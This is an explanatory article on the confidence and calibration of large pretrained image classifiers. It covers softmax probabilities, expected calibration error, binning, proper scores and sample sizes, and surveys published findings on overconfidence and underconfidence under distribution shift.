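# Calibration and confidence of large pretrained image classifiers in high-stakes use

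## What an image classifier's confidence means

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture a label from a list, such as "grey fox", "stop sign", "pneumonia" or "cracked weld". Almost all classifiers in current use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs agree with labelled examples. The classifier gives each label a probability, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. In this field, the word means only that number. A confidence of 93% sometimes corresponds to a 93% chance that the answer is right, but sometimes the actual chance is very different, and a user can't tell which from the number alone.

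Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) reported in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that large classifiers trained on very large image collections keep their answer when almost all of the image is removed. One needs only 5.4% of the image on average. They also described these classifiers as highly confident, and suggested that this combination might make them unsafe to rely on in healthcare, autonomous navigation or quality assurance.

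### From raw scores to a probability

The last step of a classifier's arithmetic produces one raw score for each label on the list. Engineers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and it has no unit; a higher one only means a better match. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply a function called the softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For n labels with scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of label k is

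pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

and the largest of these probabilities is the confidence. Take a classifier with three labels and the scores 4, 1 and 0:

| Label | Raw score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| hyena | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
| dog | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |

Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, so scores of 104, 101 and 100 give the same 93.6% confidence in "fox" as scores of 4, 1 and 0. Doubling the original scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 99.7%, and halving them lowers it to 73.6%. The answer is "fox" in every case. Rescaling the scores can therefore move a classifier's confidence to almost any level without changing how often it is right, so the formula does not tie confidence to accuracy.

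Training ties a classifier's confidence to its accuracy rather loosely. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how the two can diverge. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the error measure by raising the network's confidence in those answers, whether or not its accuracy on new pictures improves to match.

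Confidence also depends on the list of labels. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so a classifier shown a photograph of a bicycle still divides 100% among "fox", "hyena" and "dog". If somebody adds a fourth label, "jackal", which also scores 4, the confidence in "fox" drops from 93.6% to 48.4%, although the picture and the score for "fox" have not changed.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot labelling

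Few organisations have enough labelled pictures to train a good network from scratch, so training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a very large general collection. In fine-tuning, somebody trains it further on a smaller collection with the labels of interest. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, pretrained networks on as many as 303 million pictures and then fine-tuned them on smaller sets, including ImageNet, the field's standard test, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

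Before fine-tuning, the pretrained network's final layer was replaced with a new one whose weights were all zero. This layer initially gives every label the same score, so with 1,000 labels the softmax assigns each a confidence of 0.1%. Even if a network has an excellent record on holiday photographs, its confidence figures for chest X-rays develop during fine-tuning on X-rays and are not carried over from the photographs.

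Kelly and colleagues compared 15 fine-tuned classifiers, three from each of five families:

- ResNet is a convolutional network, which means that it slides small filters across the picture. Shortcuts around some of its layers make very deep versions trainable.
- Inception, also convolutional, runs filters of several sizes side by side at each level.
- The Vision Transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy and colleagues cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words, so that every patch can influence every other.
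- ConvNeXt is a ResNet that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, rebuilt step by step along the lines of a vision transformer while keeping it purely convolutional.
- EVA is a ViT that Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EVA*, scaled up to one billion parameters. They pretrained it on 29.6 million pictures by hiding 40% of the patches and having the network reconstruct features of the hidden part.

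Image classifiers that share a family name can differ in both training and size. Liu and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of a standard ResNet from 76.1% to 78.8% by changing only the training recipe. The "Base" ViT has 86 million parameters, while the "Huge" one has 632 million. A finding about confidence therefore applies to a particular checkpoint (one saved set of parameters), and evidence about a small EVA does not automatically carry over to the billion-parameter one.

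CLIP and SigLIP can label pictures without fine-tuning. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with texts from the internet. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a text. Training made the lists for matching pairs more similar. To label a picture, the user writes each candidate label into a phrase such as "A photo of a fox." CLIP computes the similarity between the picture and each phrase, multiplies the similarities by a fixed factor and applies the softmax. This is called zero-shot labelling because the user supplies no labelled examples of the task. The term "large pretrained classifier" covers models trained on a very large collection and then either fine-tuned or prompted in this way.

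The multiplying factor has a large effect on the confidence. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, and Radford and colleagues set the factor through training, up to a maximum of 100. Suppose there are only two candidate phrases, and the picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the fox phrase and 0.27 with the hyena phrase. The confidence in "fox" is 95.3% with a factor of 100 but 50.7% with a factor of 1. Rewording the phrases also affects confidence because it changes the similarities. Putting bare category names into "A photo of a…" improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%. In the same tests, zero-shot CLIP performed poorly at detecting tumours in lymph nodes and recognising German traffic signs, so its success with everyday photographs is weak evidence that it would do well in the uses that worried Kelly and colleagues.

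Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained SigLIP to judge each picture-text pair separately, using a function (the sigmoid) that converts one score into one probability without reference to any other candidate. *BiCLIP* (2026) points out, however, that people typically compute SigLIP's class probabilities with a softmax over all the candidates. If two candidate phrases score −8 and −11, the sigmoid gives the better one a probability of about 0.03%, so neither fits the picture. The softmax uses only the difference of 3 between the scores and gives the better phrase 95.3%. That figure is a probability on the assumption that one of the two labels is correct, which the user may have no grounds to assume.

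### Calibration and distribution shift

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right, and the same must hold at every other level:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A classifier is overconfident when its answers at a given confidence level are right less often than that level implies, and underconfident when they are right more often. For example, if it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, it is overconfident if only 65 are right and underconfident if 92 are.

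Calibration describes a set of answers. A single answer can be right or wrong without contradicting a confidence of 80%, so checking a classifier's calibration requires many labeled images. Even then, calibration can't be measured exactly, because confidence varies continuously and the number of images is finite. Researchers instead group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They usually summarize the gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE).

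An overall average can hide overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls a model "overconfident" if its predictions are too certain on average. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 70 are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it is not overconfident by this definition, but it is overconfident on the answers people would be most likely to accept. Good calibration also doesn't imply skill. A classifier that guesses between two equally common labels, always at 50% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but useless.

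Calibration also holds only for a given distribution of images. Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or calibrate a model and those it receives in use. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) studies it using altered and alternative versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five severities. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs collected by repeating the original procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. In practice, a new scanner or a change of season can have a similar effect.

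A classifier's confidence can stop matching its accuracy when the mix of classes changes, even if the appearance of each class does not. Suppose half the parts passing an inspection camera are defective, and the classifier is right about 80% of the parts it labels defective with 80% confidence. The factory then moves the camera to a line where only one part in ten is defective. If sound and defective parts each look just as they did before, the same classifier will still label some parts defective with 80% confidence, but only about 31 in 100 of those labels will be correct.

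### Highly confident, overconfident, or in need of few pixels

With these definitions the 2025 claim comes apart into pieces that people often run together. That a classifier is highly confident is a fact about its output alone, and one can establish it without knowing a single correct label. That its confidence exceeds its accuracy is a comparison, and it requires correct labels. That it needs little of the image is the result of a masking experiment, in which somebody writes a fixed value over most of the pixels and checks whether the label survives. Consider three invented classifiers that sort photographs of machine parts into ten types:

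| Classifier | Average confidence | Accuracy | Share of the image that keeps the answer | What is true of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 98% | 60% | highly confident |
| B | 60% | 45% | 60% | overconfident |
| C | 60% | 75% | 5% | needs little of the image |

Each classifier fits the description in the last column of its own row and neither of the other two. Classifier B is the most likely to go unnoticed because 60% confidence sounds modest, but more than half of its answers are wrong.

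Real models show a similar separation. Hekler and colleagues found that their ConvNeXt and EVA checkpoints were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Kelly and colleagues found some of the smallest sufficient pixel sets (parts of the image that keep the classifier's answer when everything else is masked) in the same two families. The two studies used different checkpoints, so this is only suggestive. The masking method is another reason for caution, because it requires only that the chosen label remain the most probable. With 1,000 labels, a label can rank first with a probability of a few per cent, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's confidence on a sufficient set may be very low.

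The paper reports accuracy and the size of the pixel sets but does not compare confidence with accuracy. The billion-parameter EVA was right on 89.4% of the 500 labeled photographs. If its average confidence on those photographs had been 85%, it would be underconfident, and at 97% it would be overconfident. "Highly confident" could describe the classifier in either case, but the safety argument depends on which one is true.

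### When a use is high-stakes

For judging confidence, a use is high-stakes when errors do serious harm and a confidence figure decides whether anyone looks again. Software that tags holiday albums may well act on confidence, but its mistakes do little harm. A radiologist may read every scan in full and treat the classifier's output as an extra. Mistakes there are grave, but the confidence figure does not decide whether a person looks. Guo and colleagues had both conditions in mind when they proposed that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure of an obstacle, and that a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

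Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 images a month through a classifier and accepts every answer with a confidence of 95% or more without review. Say that 8,000 answers meet this threshold, with an average confidence of 98%. If the classifier is calibrated, about 160 of them are wrong and nobody sees the mistakes. If the accuracy of those answers is really 93%, about 560 are wrong, but the hospital's records still show an average confidence of 98%. If the classifier is underconfident, fewer answers meet the threshold, and staff spend time reviewing images that it classified correctly. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable to overconfidence in medicine, where caution is often justified. That is reasonable as long as the hospital has enough staff to do the extra reviews.

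## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Checking a classifier's calibration takes only two facts about each image: how confident the classifier was in its answer and whether the answer was right. Nobody has to look inside the model. The check runs as follows:

1. Collect images from the place of use, with the same cameras and the same mix of cases, and leave out any image that helped to train or adjust the classifier. Have people label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
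2. Run the classifier and record the confidence of each answer and whether it is right.
3. Group answers of similar confidence. These groups are called bins.
4. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy of each bin.
5. Plot accuracy against mean confidence. This plot is a reliability diagram.
6. Average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE).

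Labelling errors limit how accurately calibration can be measured. If the people labelling the images get 2% of them wrong, those labels can't be used to confirm that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

### A worked example with 1,000 images

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and its answers fall into three bins:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Gap × share of answers |
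|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 564 | 94% | 4 points | 0.0240 |
| 85% | 250 | 205 | 82% | 3 points | 0.0075 |
| 60% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 10 points | 0.0150 |

On a reliability diagram, the points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. All three points here lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint. If the top bin runs from 90% to 100%, plotting its 94% accuracy at the midpoint of 95% would make the bin look almost perfectly calibrated.

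*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the usual formula for the ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0.0240 + 0.0075 + 0.0150 = 0.0465, or 4.65 percentage points. The 60% bin has the widest gap on the diagram but adds less to the ECE than the top bin, which holds four times as many answers. A reliability diagram is therefore hard to interpret unless it shows how many answers each point represents.

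### What the average leaves out

Suppose that 50 of the 600 answers in the top bin name a rare class, such as an unusual tumour, and only 30 of these are right. Their accuracy is 60%, which is 38 points below their 98% confidence. Of the other 550 answers, 534 are right, so their accuracy is 97.1% and their gap is less than one point. The ECE is still 0.0465, because the formula uses only the bin's total of 564 right answers. Yet two in five of the patients told with 98% confidence that they have the rare tumour don't have it. Anyone relying on the classifier should repeat the check for every subgroup that matters, such as each label, hospital, camera or lighting condition.

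Subgroups used to check calibration should be defined by something known when the classifier answers, such as the label it chose, and not by the true label. If 10% of a factory's parts are defective, a classifier that calls every part "sound" with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 90% of the time. Grouping by true label would make it look 90 points overconfident on defective parts and 10 points underconfident on sound ones. The factory needs to know that the classifier misses every defect, but this is a failure of detection, not calibration.

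The ECE also doesn't show whether confidence is above or below accuracy in each bin. A second classifier could have the same right and wrong answers but mean confidences of 90%, 79% and 40% in the three bins. Each gap would be as large as before but in the opposite direction, so the ECE would again be 0.0465. The direction matters in practice because underconfidence wastes reviewers' time, whereas overconfidence lets errors past them. Hekler and colleagues traced the sizeable ECE of several recent image models to underconfidence.

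For this reason, a report of the ECE should also give the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is +4.65 points for the first classifier and −4.65 for the second. Some authors subtract confidence from accuracy instead, as Lane does for the "expected signed calibration error", so that a positive value means underconfidence. The signed gap is not enough alone, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The 200 answers in the earlier example were 10 points overconfident at 90% confidence and 10 points underconfident at 60%, so the signed gap is zero but the ECE is 0.10. An ECE well above the size of the signed gap means the classifier is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

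### How the choice of bins changes the result

Real confidences spread over the whole range, so someone has to choose the boundaries between bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice. With these bins, most of a confident classifier's answers fall in the top one or two, and the accuracy measured in the nearly empty bins is mostly chance. Equal-mass bins avoid this problem because each holds the same number of answers, but where answers are sparse, one bin may cover a wide range of confidence.

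Wide bins can hide errors. If the 200 answers at 90% and 60% confidence shared one bin, the ECE would fall from 0.10 to zero. Narrow bins can show errors that don't exist, because the measured accuracy of a small group differs from its true accuracy by chance, and the formula counts every difference as a positive error. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier might classify 200 images, all with confidence close to 80%. If these are split into ten bins of 20, each bin's accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average, and the ECE will be near 0.07 although the true error is zero. With 2,000 images in ten bins of 200, the ECE will be near 0.02. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of images and the same binning.

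Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They fixed the true relation between confidence and accuracy, generated artificial test sets from it, and compared the ECE of each set with the known true error. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width ones, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. They also proposed choosing the number by starting with two equal-mass bins and adding more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimises an upper bound on the bias.

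A simulation can also show whether a particular ECE is larger than chance would produce. It keeps the recorded confidences but randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using its confidence as the probability of being right. Repeating this many times and computing the ECE each time shows what values a calibrated classifier would get by chance. For the three bins above, the simulated values would average about 0.012, so chance is a poor explanation for an ECE of 0.0465.

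### The chosen label or every label

The standard ECE checks only the probability of the label the classifier chose. But if a classifier gives a skin image 70% for "harmless mole" and 25% for "melanoma", a doctor's decision may depend on whether the 25% is trustworthy. Class-wise calibration error therefore checks every label. It compares the probabilities the classifier gave each label across all images with how often that label was correct, then averages the errors over the labels.

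The average error across labels is hard to interpret when there are many labels, because most of the probabilities are close to zero. If a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.009 to that label's error. Lane describes a variant that counts only probabilities above a threshold, such as 1%. For a user who worries about a few dangerous labels, checking those labels separately is simpler.

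### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to what actually happened. At 98% confidence, a right answer adds −ln(0.98) = 0.02 to the total and a wrong one adds −ln(0.02) = 3.91. Lower is better for both. (Both also have versions that use the probabilities of all the labels.)

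Statisticians call scores such as the Brier score proper, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of c gives an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest, and therefore best, at c = 0.7.

Each score splits into three parts:

score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

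Discrimination is the extent to which accuracy differs between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For the Brier score, with weights equal to each bin's share of the answers, the parts are:

- calibration error: the weighted average of (confidence − accuracy)²
- discrimination: the weighted average of (bin accuracy − overall accuracy)²
- uncertainty: overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

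For the 1,000-image example, with 844 right answers, the values are as follows, up to rounding:

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0027 | 0.0234 | 0.1317 | 0.1109 |
| Log loss | 0.0199 | 0.0750 | 0.4330 | 0.3779 |

Replacing every confidence figure in the example with 84.4%, the overall accuracy, would reduce the ECE to zero. But the Brier score would worsen from 0.1109 to 0.1317, because the confidence figures would no longer help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. No threshold could then separate the answers that need review from those that don't. The factory classifier that calls every part sound with 90% confidence has the same defect. Its confidence always equals the base rate, the overall frequency of sound parts, whatever the picture contains, so it is useless despite an ECE of zero.

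But neither score can replace the ECE, because a score may improve through better discrimination while calibration stays the same or gets worse. The split is exact only when many answers share the same confidence, so one has to bin continuous confidences first, which brings back the problems of choosing bins.

In the example, the top bin accounts for 36% of the calibration error in the Brier score but 80% of it in log loss, because log loss rises steeply when a very confident answer is wrong. This makes log loss more useful than the Brier score when people accept high-confidence answers without review, but it also makes log loss sensitive to labelling errors. If the classifier gives an image's true label a confidence of 99.9999% and a person has mislabelled the image, the error adds 13.8 to the total, or 0.0138 to the average over 1,000 images, which is more than two thirds of the calibration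 error in the table.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) uses the log-loss split to study predictions on partly masked images. In this version, the discrimination term is the mutual information between prediction and label, which is how much knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label.

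### How many images the check needs

A measured accuracy should come with a 95% interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. Statisticians call it a confidence interval, though it has nothing to do with the classifier's confidence. The simplest version extends in each direction by

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of images. For the rare class in the example, with 30 of 50 answers right, this is about 14 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That is enough to establish overconfidence at 98%, but the gap could be 24 points or 52.

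The same formula gives margins of 1.9 points for the top bin, 4.8 for the middle one and 8 for the lowest. The top and lowest bins are therefore almost certainly overconfident, but the 3-point gap in the middle bin may be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues measured 89.4% accuracy for the large EVA on 500 photographs, with a margin of 2.7 points. Even if they had reported a mean confidence of 91%, those photographs could not have shown that the model was overconfident.

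Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Measuring the accuracy of rare-class predictions to within 2 percentage points would take about 2,300 such predictions. If they make up 5% of all predictions, people would have to label 46,000 randomly chosen images. Running the classifier on a large unlabelled collection and having people label only the images it assigns to the rare class takes less labelling.

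The simple formula is unreliable near 100%. If all of 50 answers are right, it gives a margin of zero, even though the classifier could still get other images wrong. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 93% to 100% here. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measures the coverage of such methods by drawing many samples from a population with a known proportion and counting how often each method's interval contains that proportion.

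Showing that a classifier is very accurate takes many test cases. A classifier that is wrong on average once in 1,000 cases has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of getting through n cases without an error, and this drops to 5% at about n = 3,000. Claiming at least 99.9% accuracy with the usual 95% assurance therefore requires about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. Checking that answers given with 99.9% confidence are right at least that often requires the same number of such answers.

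All these figures assume that the images are independent. Fifty scans from ten patients carry less information than fifty scans from fifty patients. If the classifier got either all or none of each patient's scans right, the margin for 60% accuracy would be about 30 points instead of 14. Checking many subgroups can also mislead, because among 20 perfectly calibrated subgroups, one on average will appear miscalibrated by chance at the 95% level. Testing on new images can show whether the miscalibration is real.

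### Intervals for the calibration error itself

The signed gap is an ordinary average, so its interval is easy to compute. In the example, the gap is 4.65 points, give or take about 2. An interval for the ECE is harder to compute because the ECE takes absolute values. A common approach is the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 answers at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ECE. Doing this many times shows how much the ECE varies. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when the error is small.

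Sun and colleagues' own method uses squared gaps. In the example, the square root of the average squared gap is 0.052. Chance inflates this figure too, so they take the difference between outcome and confidence for each image, multiply the differences for every pair of images in a bin, and use the average product in place of that bin's squared gap. Chance errors in two separate images are as likely to push the product down as up, so the inflation disappears on average. In the example, this correction lowers 0.052 to 0.047. They then build an interval that allows for the estimate behaving differently when the true error is zero. If the interval includes zero, the test data don't show that the model is miscalibrated. With few images, this may happen even if the model is poorly calibrated.

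*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It trains a second model on part of the test data to predict how often answers are right at each confidence level, then uses that model on the remaining data only to judge whether each confidence is too high or too low. Where confidence appears too high, the estimate adds confidence minus outcome, and where it appears too low, outcome minus confidence. Misjudging the direction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error. The method can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In tests on two-class problems with a known true error, most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE. The tests used tabular data, not images, and in problems with more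 than two classes V-ECE typically recovered only about 72% of the true error.

If an estimate of calibration error tends to be too low, a large value is good evidence of a problem, but a safety case needs an upper limit on the error. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) derive such limits for two-class classifiers in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*. They explain that no amount of data is enough to set a limit without an assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. For example, accuracy could be 100% at a confidence of 80.01% and 60% at 80.02%, and any ordinary bin would hide the error by averaging the two to 80%. Two ways around this are to assume that accuracy rises steadily with confidence, or to smooth out such jumps by adding a little random noise to the classifier's output. In their tests, a small amount of noise barely affected how well the classifiers separated the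 two classes. Their best method still needs about ten million labelled examples to certify the error to within one or two percentage points.

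## How well calibrated large pretrained classifiers are

Published measurements of large pretrained classifiers differ on the size of the calibration error and even on whether the models are overconfident or underconfident. Some of this variation comes from changes in training methods over time, and some from differences between checkpoints that share a name.

### Older networks and the first vision transformers

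Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the networks of the time, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. Larger networks tended to be worse, and calibration deteriorated even as accuracy improved. This trend suggested that today's very large classifiers would be badly overconfident.

In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 models and found no such trend. The newest families, including ViT, were both accurate and well calibrated. A large ViT classified 88.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.017, and a smaller one classified 80.6% correctly with an ECE of 0.010. Within most families, the larger models had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary photographs but usually had lower error on corrupted images.

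Most models in that comparison were slightly overconfident on ordinary photographs, and became more overconfident as the images differed more from the training data. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of convolutional networks, was underconfident. It was the only family whose developers had used label smoothing, which trains a model to assign the correct label a probability below 100%.

### Six classifiers on ordinary photographs

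Hekler and colleagues revisited the question in 2025 with six publicly available checkpoints. They classed three as traditional (ResNet, ViT and the Swin Transformer, which processes images in small windows) and three as current-generation (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, a vision transformer pretrained by filling in hidden patches). Each classifier labelled 45,000 ImageNet photographs, at first without any correction to its confidence.

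The current-generation classifiers were more accurate than the traditional networks but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident, whereas the traditional networks tended to be overconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident and ViT overconfident at every confidence level, the more accurate ConvNeXt had a mean confidence of about 77%, compared with about 86% for ViT. This seems inconsistent with Kelly and colleagues' description of such models as highly confident, although they tested other checkpoints.

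The pattern held with 25 and 50 bins as well as with 15. The division into generations is less certain, because it rests on one checkpoint per architecture and the two groups differ in more than age. ResNet and Swin were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, while all three current-generation networks were pretrained on a larger dataset. ViT was also pretrained on a larger dataset but was not underconfident, so this can't fully explain the difference.

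### Why calibration error can fall as images get worse

Hekler and colleagues then tested the same classifiers on the 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet in ImageNet-C. As the corruption became more severe, the ECE of the traditional networks rose steadily, while the ECE of the current-generation networks fell even though they made more mistakes.

Results were similar on ImageNet-V2, the set of newer photographs. Compared with the original photographs, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the current-generation networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the traditional ones. On ImageNet-A, the traditional networks were much worse calibrated, while the current-generation ones stayed about the same and ConvNeXt improved slightly. ImageNet-A is especially hard for the ResNet that Hekler and colleagues tested, because it was a ResNet-50 and the set consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

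The falling error has a simple explanation. When images get worse, accuracy and confidence both drop, but confidence drops by less. In a classifier that starts out underconfident, accuracy comes down towards confidence and the gap closes. If the classifier starts out overconfident, the gap widens. Here are two invented classifiers, one of each kind:

| Images | Underconfident at first: accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Overconfident at first: accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
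|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | −9 points | 82% | 86% | +4 points |
| Moderately damaged | 74% | 70% | −4 points | 68% | 78% | +10 points |
| Severely damaged | 52% | 57% | +5 points | 42% | 63% | +21 points |

Moderate damage cuts the first classifier's gap by more than half, but the classifier itself has not improved, and its error rate has risen from 14% to 26%. With more damage, the gap closes and the classifier then becomes overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that current-generation networks typically moved this way, towards good calibration or slight overconfidence, but ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

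*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had already described this effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned against interpreting it as robustness. Underconfidence suits damaged images but makes a classifier worse calibrated on good ones. Recalibrating on ordinary photographs also removes the benefit, and EVA was worse calibrated on heavily damaged images after this step than without it.

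### Checkpoints that share a name

Models with the same architecture name can have very different calibration errors. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, tested a ConvNeXt of the same "Base" size, also pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the standard one. Its ECE was 0.025, about a quarter of Hekler and colleagues' figure.

Both groups used 15 bins. Different bin boundaries are unlikely to explain the difference in ECE, because if a classifier is underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence wherever the boundaries lie. The accuracies also differ (85.5% against 86.2%), which suggests that the two groups tested different checkpoints or prepared the images differently. Vishniakov and colleagues also describe their fine-tuned networks as slightly underconfident, so the two groups agree on the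 direction of the miscalibration.

They compared these networks with zero-shot models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and repeated the test on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories:

| Classifier | Size | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ConvNeXt | Base | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Fine-tuned ConvNeXt | Large | 0.029 | 0.022 |
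| Fine-tuned ViT | Base | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fine-tuned ViT | Large | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ConvNeXt | Base | 0.085 | 0.141 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ConvNeXt | Large | 0.017 | 0.080 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT | Base | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT | Large | 0.030 | 0.094 |

In the fine-tuned rows, the larger network has a slightly higher error on ordinary photographs and a lower one on the renditions, as in the 2021 comparison. But ConvNeXt is better calibrated than ViT here, whereas the best families in 2021 were not convolutional. ViT also beat ConvNeXt in Hekler and colleagues' ImageNet test. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2021 result to its older convolutional networks. That may be right, but it can't explain Hekler and colleagues' result, which also involved a ConvNeXt.

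### Softened labels as a possible cause

Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other, so it keeps pushing confidence up. Label smoothing takes some of the target away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With 1,000 labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct label's target is 0.9001 and every other label's is 0.0001. A network that met these targets exactly would have a confidence of 90% on every image, even if all its answers were right.

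Mixing images also softens the labels. A method called mixup blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% fox and 30% hyena has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Hekler and colleagues list CutMix, a related method that pastes part of one picture into another, among the techniques used in recent networks.

*On Mixup Training* (2019) isolated the effect of softened labels by blending the pictures as usual but giving each blend the full label of whichever picture contributed more. This kept the extra variety and removed the softening. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that mixing the pictures alone brought no calibration benefit, so the benefit of mixup seems to come from the softened labels.

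*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports the other experiment, in which researchers trained versions of EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C. Smoothing lowered confidence. Before any correction, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on how badly the images were damaged. After the researchers corrected each version's average confidence on ordinary photographs, the version without smoothing was best calibrated at every severity. Smoothing had shifted the confidence without making it more informative.

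Softened labels can also lower confidence too much. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that averaging the predictions of several networks trained on softened labels led to underconfidence because the reductions in confidence compounded. Strong smoothing raised the ECE.

None of these experiments compared ConvNeXt, EVA or BEiT models trained with and without softened labels. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and training methods as possible causes of the underconfidence they measured, but say that separating them would take large training runs beyond the scope of their study. Softened labels are the best-supported explanation because they produce the same effect in other networks, but the evidence for these three is circumstantial.

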